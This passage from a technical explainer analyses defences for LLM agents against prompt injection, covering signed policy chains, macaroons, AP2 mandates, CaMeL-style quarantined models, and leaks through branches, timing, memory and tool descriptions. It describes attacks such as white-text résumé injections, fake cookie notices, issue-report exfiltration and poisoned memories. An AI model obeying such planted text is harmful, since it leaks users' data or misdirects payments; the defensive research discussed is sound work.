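If someone later inserts "the user is an administrator" into the history, the hashes no longer match. A counter goes up with every call, so a request signed for an earlier state fails. A tool can also require evidence that an earlier step took place. For example, the payment tool could reject requests until the history contains a signed register lookup.

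Like a signature, the hash chain protects a result only after the system has recorded it. If the agent fetches an email containing the sentence about the administrator, the system hashes the email like any other text and the chain remains valid.

### Why permissions never grow

Let π(P) be the set of actions that policy P permits, meaning those in A but not in D that satisfy C. Suppose a child policy P′ has A′ = A ∩ B, D′ = D ∪ E and C′ = C ∧ F, where the tool, the organisation or the agent supplies B, E and F.

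Take any action x in π(P′). It is in A ∩ B, so it is in A. It is outside D ∪ E, so it is outside D. It satisfies both C and F, so it satisfies C. Therefore x is also in π(P), which means that π(P′) ⊆ π(P). Repeating the argument for each step gives

π(Pₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ π(P₁) ⊆ π(P₀).

Therefore, if the root prompt denies an action, no derived prompt can permit it. The same argument applies to macaroons, because a request that satisfies four restrictions also satisfies any three of them.

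Rajagopalan and Rao describe C′ as the most restrictive of the constraints. This is clear for spending limits, where the lowest limit is the most restrictive. But if one constraint is "before noon" and the other is "to a registered supplier", neither is stricter, and the software has to enforce both.

### Where the proof stops

The proof compares each permission with the one before it, so the protection it gives depends on the first permission. As with Progent, if the root policy allows payments to any account, an attacker could narrow it to allow payments only to their own.

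The macaroon for Alder Paper has a similar gap because it restricts the account, the amount and the time but not the type of action. If the payment tool later gains a function for standing orders, the helper could set one up for €1,240 a month. Birgisson and colleagues discuss the same problem for a storage service that adds a delete operation, and recommend that the service reject old macaroons for new operations.

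The chain doesn't limit the number of payments either. With the macaroon alone, the helper could pay €1,240 a hundred times before one o'clock, or the bookkeeping agent could give copies to five helpers. Each payment would satisfy every restriction. Prakash's budgets also set a ceiling only for each token, so the software that runs the agents has to track total spending. The payment tool should therefore accept the identifier for only one payment, however many agents hold macaroons based on it.

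Restrictions also limit only the agents that receive the restricted permission. The bookkeeping agent can choose not to add the time limit, and if it leaks its own copy, t₂, the helper can use that copy and ignore the limit. The controller should therefore add every restriction that matters to the company before the first handover.

Authenticated prompts have a further weakness if an attacker controls an agent with a signing key. The agent could write a policy wider than its parent's and give it a valid signature. Rajagopalan and Rao say that the system verifies the chain of parents, but their pseudocode for the check at each tool verifies only the caller's signature and then uses the policy attached to the call. The check limits the damage by intersecting that policy with the tool's and the organisation's. To enforce the user's restrictions, it would also have to recompute the policy from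 the signed parent.

The sets in the proof also have to match the resources people meant to protect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to read `cred.txt`, and the policy supposedly blocks it by forbidding names that match `*credential*`. Under ordinary wildcard rules `cred.txt` doesn't match, so the agent could read the file unless another rule stopped it.

Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their system doesn't check intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They summarise the problem of policy writing as "garbage in, garbage out" and consider it the system's biggest limitation.

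The paper nevertheless reports that the system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. The tests used representative attacks in six categories: injection, obfuscation, semantic drift, context poisoning, tool chaining and replay. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't judge how reliable the detection rate is. The defence against semantic drift, in which an attacker rephrases a forbidden request, relies on an optional model that scores how far an instruction has moved from the root prompt. The paper describes this model as advisory, and the proof doesn't cover it.

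### Signed messages between agents

When the helper reports back to the bookkeeping agent, its message may contain text from an email, and the bookkeeping agent may trust that text because it came from the helper. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks that exploit this kind of trust on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output.

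The evaluation covered 14 attack routes, with 50 attack texts per route, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The reported figure for each route is the highest success rate among the three models. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The agents already had instructions in the system's prompts to reject unauthorised requests.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences. The first signed every message and attached its provenance, including which agents had contributed to it. The second checked the format and length of messages and used a classifier to screen them for instructions. The third limited each agent to the tools for its role, and the fourth looked for unusual patterns of communication.

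| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Message screening | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing with provenance reduced attacks between agents by 91% but had no effect on attacks through user input or tool output. A signature can't stop hostile text in a document that the agent was supposed to read.

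Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together lowered the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the bottom row of their figures for the four groups averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes in each group.

The 91% is also hard to explain. The paper credits signing with stopping three of the four routes between agents, because injected text can't forge a signature. The fourth, flooding the receiving agent with text, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing left that rate unchanged and stopped the other routes completely, the average success rate would be 7%, well above 2.8%. In one of the other three routes, an agent that has already followed an injection passes on hostile instructions in its own output, which the system would normally sign like any other message. The recorded provenance may have helped more than the signature, since it lets the receiver see that a message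 drew on an outside document, but the test didn't measure their effects separately.

The researchers refined the attack texts against the original prompts, then kept them fixed when they tested the defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. The models are also old.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives clearer evidence about provenance. It extends CaMeL, which tags each value with its sources, to systems with several agents. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, attacks succeeded an average of 0.2% of the time, or about twice in 949 attempts per model. In every successful attack, data had lost its tags between agents, so the receiving agent treated it as clean. When the tags travelled with the data, no attack succeeded. The improvement is only 0.2 percentage points, and the benchmark may be too easy, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

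A message from the helper should keep the labels of whatever the helper has read. If the helper reports that Alder Paper has a new account number, the label should still show that the number came from an email. The helper's controller can sign the label and text together so that no program in between can remove the label.

### Payment mandates

AP2, Google's system of signed mandates for shopping agents, uses a limited form of attenuation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, they see the final checkout and sign it. If the user is away, they sign an open mandate in advance, which contains the shopping agent's public key and constraints on the purchase. The agent later fills in the details and signs a closed mandate with its own key.

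Suppose the office manager wants to buy printer paper for at most €150 by Friday. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The manager reads the constraints on a screen that no language model controls and approves the signed open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
2. The agent finds paper for €124, and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both tied to that checkout.
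4. The company that stores the manager's card details, which AP2 calls the credential provider, checks the payment against the open mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks the purchase against its own copy of the checkout and the manager's constraints, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.

Ordinary code must perform all these checks, even if a company uses a language model for other work. A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key, whereas anyone can use a stolen macaroon unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular holder.

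The specification forbids the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Otherwise one approval for €150 could pay for several purchases. But this rule applies to the agent, which the specification also treats as a potential attacker. A credential provider could enforce the rule by recording which open mandates it has already accepted, though it wouldn't see purchases made through a different provider.

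Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications. On 28 July 2026, Lumar (2026), which tracks such protocols, classed AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified production use by a third party.

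Other organisations are working on the same problem. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for payment companies to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect the competing systems. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

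AP2 would not suit the invoice agent well, because Alder Paper sends an invoice by email and never signs a checkout. Version 0.2 also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The bookkeeping agent would still need a macaroon or a Biscuit token to give its helper a narrower permission.

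## How can an attack succeed when every check passes?

Even if the invoice agent has all the protections described so far and they all work, an attacker can still write the emails that the quarantined model reads, and so influence which of the acceptable values it returns.

### False values in valid fields

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that ranks job applicants. A quarantined model reads each résumé and returns values in a fixed format, such as years of experience. The privileged model has already written a sentence with blanks for the names and figures, and ordinary code fills them in. Suppose an applicant with two years of experience adds an instruction in tiny white text, and the quarantined model returns 12. The validator accepts 12 as a plausible number of years, and the applicant moves up the list.

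The design limits the damage because a separate run reads each résumé, so hidden text in one can't lower another applicant's score. But if the company interviews only five people, an honest applicant may still lose a place.

A false bug report can mislead the bug-fixing agent built by Jacob and colleagues in a similar way. Its quarantined model gives the privileged model the file and line numbers of suspicious code. An attacker who wants a security hole to stay open could make the quarantined model name the wrong file. That file exists and the line numbers are in range, so the privileged model looks for the fault in sound code and may break it trying to fix it. The quarantined judge that later picks a repair plan reads the same report, so the attacker may mislead it too.

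Jacob and colleagues define prompt injection as input that makes a model deviate from its task. A model misled by a false bug report is still doing its task, so they leave such attacks out of their threat model. They call this manipulation "arguably distinct from prompt injection" but accept that it can cause harm. The exclusion is reasonable because a well-written lie can also fool a human recruiter, and no arrangement of models and controllers can establish where an applicant used to work.

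But the white text doesn't fit this description. A human reading the résumé would have seen two years, but the quarantined model returned 12 because it followed a planted instruction. This was therefore a prompt injection, even though its only effect was a false number.

Lies in the visible text and false extractions require different checks. To catch a lie, defenders need an outside record, such as a reference from a former employer or, for an invoice, a purchase order. They can catch a false extraction by comparing the extracted value with the document. For example, the quarantined model could return the passage it relied on, and the controller could confirm that the passage appears in the visible text and show it beside the extracted value.

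Someone then has to read those passages, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Quotations also don't show what the model left out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this for an agent that recommends products. A quoted review may support the recommended product, but it doesn't show why the agent passed over the others. Reviewers can also learn which kinds of passage the agent quotes and write more of them.

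### Steering the plan into the wrong branch

A false value can do more harm when the plan branches on it. Suppose the user writes, "If Crane Cleaning has confirmed the December visits, pay its invoice. If not, cancel the contract." The privileged model turns this into a program with two branches, and one Boolean from the quarantined model selects between them. The user's request covers both actions, so the rule engine allows either. If a forged email in Crane Cleaning's name leads the quarantined model to return the wrong Boolean, the program could cancel the contract.

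*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this "branch steering" and tests it on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. When the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The controller then follows the matching branch.

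Cookie notices are a convenient target because most browsing plans include a step to dismiss them. The researchers placed a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the notice's position, the agent clicked on it, and the browser opened a page the attacker controlled. In a second attack, they altered the pixels of a banner. The plan required a link to a database of natural products, but the vision model chose a link to a particular drug and gave a plausible reason.

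The study left out the policies that CaMeL and FIDES apply to tool calls because they are hard to write for clicks. A click can close a notice or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers instead tested two ways of cross-checking the vision model's answers. One compared them with the web page's underlying structure, and the other had another model examine the screenshot.

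| | Page structure | Page structure and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notices detected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on harmless tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

These figures don't show which method is better, because the combined check faced a more sophisticated advertisement. The samples are also small. The altered pixels got past even the combined check. Adding that check raised the two-model agent's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

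An attacker who steers a branch is still limited to the steps that the privileged model wrote. The paper describes what a plan must contain for an attacker to reach various goals.

| Attacker's goal | What the attack requires |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to a hostile website | one search for something predictable, such as a cookie notice |
| Make the task fail | one search that the attacker can misdirect |
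| Transfer money or submit a form | a plan that already includes this step, at least two consistent false answers, and a user who is logged in |
| Steal data | a plan that reads data and later sends it, with false answers at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | impossible |

The invoice agent's plan includes payments by design, so it meets the first condition for moving money. But the rule engine can check a payment's arguments in a way it can't check a click, so a false answer could at worst cause a payment to the wrong supplier.

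For the Crane Cleaning request, the developer should assume that the attacker chooses the branch and ask whether each outcome is acceptable. The company has already accepted the risk of a mistaken payment below the cap. It probably hasn't accepted that an email can cancel a contract, so that branch should stop and ask the user. The user then has to answer a question even when Crane Cleaning really has pulled out.

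### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

An attack can also combine actions that are harmless separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a user's files. Before reading anything, the agent commits to two commands, `find` to search for files and `mv` to move them. An injection in a file can't add a third command, but it can influence which files the agent searches for and where the agent moves them. The agent could find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive using only those two commands.

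One suggested defense is to have an isolated model read each file and return only a Boolean or a category. If the controller also takes the destination from the user's request, a hostile file can affect only what happens to that file, though it might still end up in the wrong folder. This design doesn't suit every task, since an agent may have to read several drafts together to work out which one is final.

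*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a reported attack that followed the same pattern. A user asked an agent to look at the open problem reports for a public software project on GitHub. An attacker had filed a report containing an instruction to collect information about the project's author and publish it in a proposed change to that project. The agent did so, publishing data from the user's private projects. It had permission both to read those projects and to propose public changes.

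That agent had no quarantined model, but the combination of permissions would be just as dangerous in a plan that passed private data from one step to the next. Dongol proves, in a simplified model of the attack, that withdrawing the publishing tool as soon as the agent reads a report prevents the leak. But withdrawing the tool also stops the agent from proposing a fix for the reported problem, which may be what the user wanted.

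Labels are less restrictive, because they carry information from one step to the next. If a file's label lists its permitted readers, the controller can refuse to move it to a drive that other people can read. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plans against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. Such a rule could forbid any path that reads private data and later publishes something.

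Someone still has to recognize which permissions are dangerous in combination. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent save payment reports in a shared folder and also lets it give the bookkeeping firm access to that folder. The accounts department may have granted the first permission, and whoever manages the firm's contract may have granted the second. Together, the permissions let the agent show the firm every payment the company has made, and both departments may have missed this.

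A limit on the number of actions doesn't control which actions are taken. In another of Dongol's examples, an assistant is allowed to send only one message per task. It has read the user's calendar and a secret reset code, and the user wants it to answer meeting requests. An attacker sends a genuine request but adds an instruction to include the code. If the model follows that instruction before sending the planned reply, the one permitted message carries the code and the monitor blocks the reply. The limit would have worked if the assistant had been set to send the calendar before reading any email, but then the message couldn't have been a reply.

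### Text that someone reads later

The privileged model never sees the text behind an opaque reference, but the controller may show that text to a person. Willison warned of this risk when he proposed the two-model design. In his example, an injection encodes private data as a block of characters that look meaningless and tells the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. The agent takes no forbidden action, because the user sends the data.

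The displayed text can also contain a link with private data in its address, and clicking it sends that data to the attacker. An image can send the data without a click, because the application requests the image from the attacker's server as soon as it displays the message. Willison recommends allowing only links to approved sites and images from them. A user who wants to open a new supplier's website then has to find the address some other way.

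In the invoice agent, the danger is the memo shown in the payment report. Suppose it reads "Invoice 2047, please note our new telephone number", followed by a thief's number. The controller has correctly kept this text away from the privileged model, but an accountant who later needs to confirm a change of bank account may call the number in the report. Marking the memo as text from an email would help, but the accountant should still take telephone numbers only from the register.

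Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a quarantined model that leaks private data by encoding it in invisible characters in an email reply to an attacker. A careful user could read the whole reply and approve it without noticing. The controller can remove invisible characters, but a model can also encode information in its choice of ordinary words, and no filter can reliably remove that.

A policy that allows email only within the company prevents this leak, but the draft could still ask a colleague to approve a security request or ignore an alert, and the colleague would see a message from someone they trust. The draft could also contain an injection for the colleague's own assistant. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a programming agent without permission to install software could write code that requires a malicious package, then leave the user to install it when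 the code doesn't run.

It is safer to withhold private data from any model that drafts a reply to a stranger. Dongol shows why with two versions of an agent that gives a quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, then tries to send its reply to the attacker. In the version without labels, the model can copy the notes into the reply. The other version uses CaMeL-style labels, which mark the reply as private because the notes were among its inputs, so the monitor refuses to send it. Dongol proves that the monitor blocks the reply however the quarantined model behaves.

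But the monitor also blocks every legitimate reply, since a legitimate reply has the same inputs. Developers could often avoid this by dividing the work. If the reply needs only a free hour from the calendar, one model can draft the text without seeing the calendar, and the controller can then insert the hour.

### Leaks through the branch taken

Labels follow data as a program copies or combines it, but a program can also reveal a value without copying it. Suppose a playing card is secret and anyone may see what this program prints:

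```
if card == "red":
    print("tea")
else:
    print("coffee")
```

The developer wrote both words in advance, and neither is secret. A system that labels only the data would allow both print commands, but anyone who sees "tea" knows the card is red. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because the information passes through the choice of branch.

Dongol describes an agent whose plan asks the quarantined model a question about the user's notes and an attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. The answer normally depends only on the email, but an injection can make it depend on the notes instead. Both digits pass the label check because both are public constants.

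Dongol counts this as a leak by comparing the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also have learned from the reference agent. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is therefore still relatively secure when an attacker uses an injection to get the calendar, because they could have gotten it by asking for a meeting. In the example with the two digits, the reference agent never reveals anything about the notes, so the agent that leaks them is not relatively secure.

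A system can stop implicit flows by also labeling everything inside a branch according to the condition that selected the branch. CaMeL's strict mode does this. In the card example, both print commands would count as secret, so the program could no longer print either word. A plan that makes many decisions based on private data could soon be unable to send anything.

Even then, it is easy to miss a case. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program takes the branch that changes the variable. A program can exploit this with two steps, as in an old example from the research literature, adapted here to the card:

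```
other = True
red = True
if card == "red":
    other = False
if other:
    red = False
```

If the card is red, the program changes `other` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the last line, so `red` stays true and keeps its public label. If the card is black, `other` stays true and public, and the last line makes `red` false but leaves it public. Either way, `red` reveals the colour of the card but has a public label.

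Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. If a policy blocks a plan, an ordinary loop lets the system try again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. Strictly limiting retries would reduce the leak, but the agent would then recover from fewer harmless errors.

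These problems were partly expected. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated side channels in their system. FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through a program's choice of branch. Garby and colleagues consider such compromises defensible but point out that a reviewer may be unable to tell an intended exception from a real leak.

The practical risk depends on who writes the program. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes it before any email can influence it, so an attacker can't make the model write a plan with one of these flaws. They would need to find a task for which the model's plan already contains one. The example with the two digits seems the most likely to occur, because many ordinary requests amount to "check this, then reply yes or no".

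### Refusals, errors and timing

An attacker may also learn something from whether and when an action happens. Suppose the company pays invoices below €5,000 on the day they arrive but holds larger ones until the accountant has looked at them. A supplier who sends invoices for different amounts can work out the cap from the payment dates, and might also notice from longer delays when the accountant is away.

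Dongol gives a more precise example. A user approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows one message with that text. The agent then follows an injected instruction to send a private value before the reply. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks it and the planned reply goes out as usual. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the injected message and then refuses the planned one as a second message. The attacker receives the same text either way, but it arrives one step earlier if they match, which confirms that the private value equals the reply. This would seldom be useful, but it shows that tying an approval to exact arguments doesn't remove every leak.

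A refusal can also leak private information. Suppose a private setting determines whether an agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the agent request that tool. An attacker who can see the resulting error message learns the setting, even though the tool sends nothing outside. How much leaks also depends on what the error contains. When Dongol's label-checking agent refuses to send a reply based on private notes, telling an attacker which tool the monitor refused is harmless, but if the attacker can also see the refused message, the refusal doesn't protect the notes.

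Reading can leak information too. An injection could make an agent open one of two web pages depending on a secret. An attacker who runs both pages can see in the server's records which one the agent requested. A rule that blocks visits to untrusted sites after the first one would prevent this, but it would make the agent nearly useless for research.

The company can reduce these leaks by giving outsiders the same brief response for every refusal and sending all payments in a weekly batch. The batch would hide most differences in timing, but the company would lose Alder Paper's discount for prompt payment. Since the threat model assumes that the attacker knows the rules, hiding the €5,000 cap probably isn't worth losing the discount. The company would have a stronger reason to give it up if delays revealed customers' private information.

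### Text with the wrong source

Every decision based on provenance depends on the first label being correct, and that label is wrong when a user pastes someone else's text into a request. If an accountant copies a supplier's email into the chat and adds "please deal with this", the privileged model reads the whole email as though the accountant had written it, so the quarantined model, the validator and the labels provide no protection.

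The interface could put pasted text in a separate box and send it to the quarantined model by default. This would annoy users who want the agent to follow their own pasted notes. They could mark the text as their own, but a user who didn't notice a hidden instruction in an email could easily mark the email as trusted too.

Developers can also forget to label a source. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a new tool that fetches web pages could introduce hostile text without causing an error. Garby and colleagues' programming language also treats unlabelled values as trusted and public. Its security proofs are still correct, but they don't cover secrets that nobody labelled as secret. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer. New tools would then fail until someone labelled them, which is inconvenient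 but easy to notice.

Agents that keep memories between tasks can lose track of where information came from, even if they labelled its source correctly at first. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024. A document or web page made the assistant store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into every later conversation. The instruction made the assistant display an image in each answer. The image's address contained the user's messages, so loading the image sent them to the attacker.

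In Dongol's version, the monitor withdraws permission to fetch images whenever the agent reads a web page. A new session starts with an empty conversation, so the monitor restores the permission. The agent then loads its memory, which contains the attacker's instruction, and the monitor treats that memory as part of the new session. The attack succeeds even though the rule about web pages works correctly, because the instruction no longer appears to come from a web page.

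The attack fails if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted and withdraws the agent's permissions to fetch images and write new memories when the agent loads it. But an agent that loads its memory at the start of every session would then always have those restrictions. It would be more convenient to store each memory with its original label, so that the user's own preferences remain trusted. This works only if the label stays attached whenever the agent summarises or rewrites the memory.

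The invoice agent could make the same mistake with a note such as "Alder Paper has moved to a new bank". If the note came from an email on Monday, it should still count as email text the following week. The register prevents the agent from paying the new account, but an accountant who sees the note among the company's own records may be more likely to add the account to the register.

Tool descriptions are another easily overlooked source of attacks. The privileged model reads them to learn what each tool does, and some come from outside companies. Dongol discusses a malicious server that hides an instruction in a tool's description, telling the agent to pass the user's secret key to that tool. In a variant, the description tells the agent to send the user's email to the attacker through a different, trusted server, so blocking only the malicious server's tools doesn't stop the attack.

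An outside supplier could use a tool description to write directly to the privileged model. To prevent this, the company could have someone review each description and keep a fixed copy, so that the supplier's later changes wouldn't reach the model automatically. Someone would have to repeat the review whenever the tool changed.
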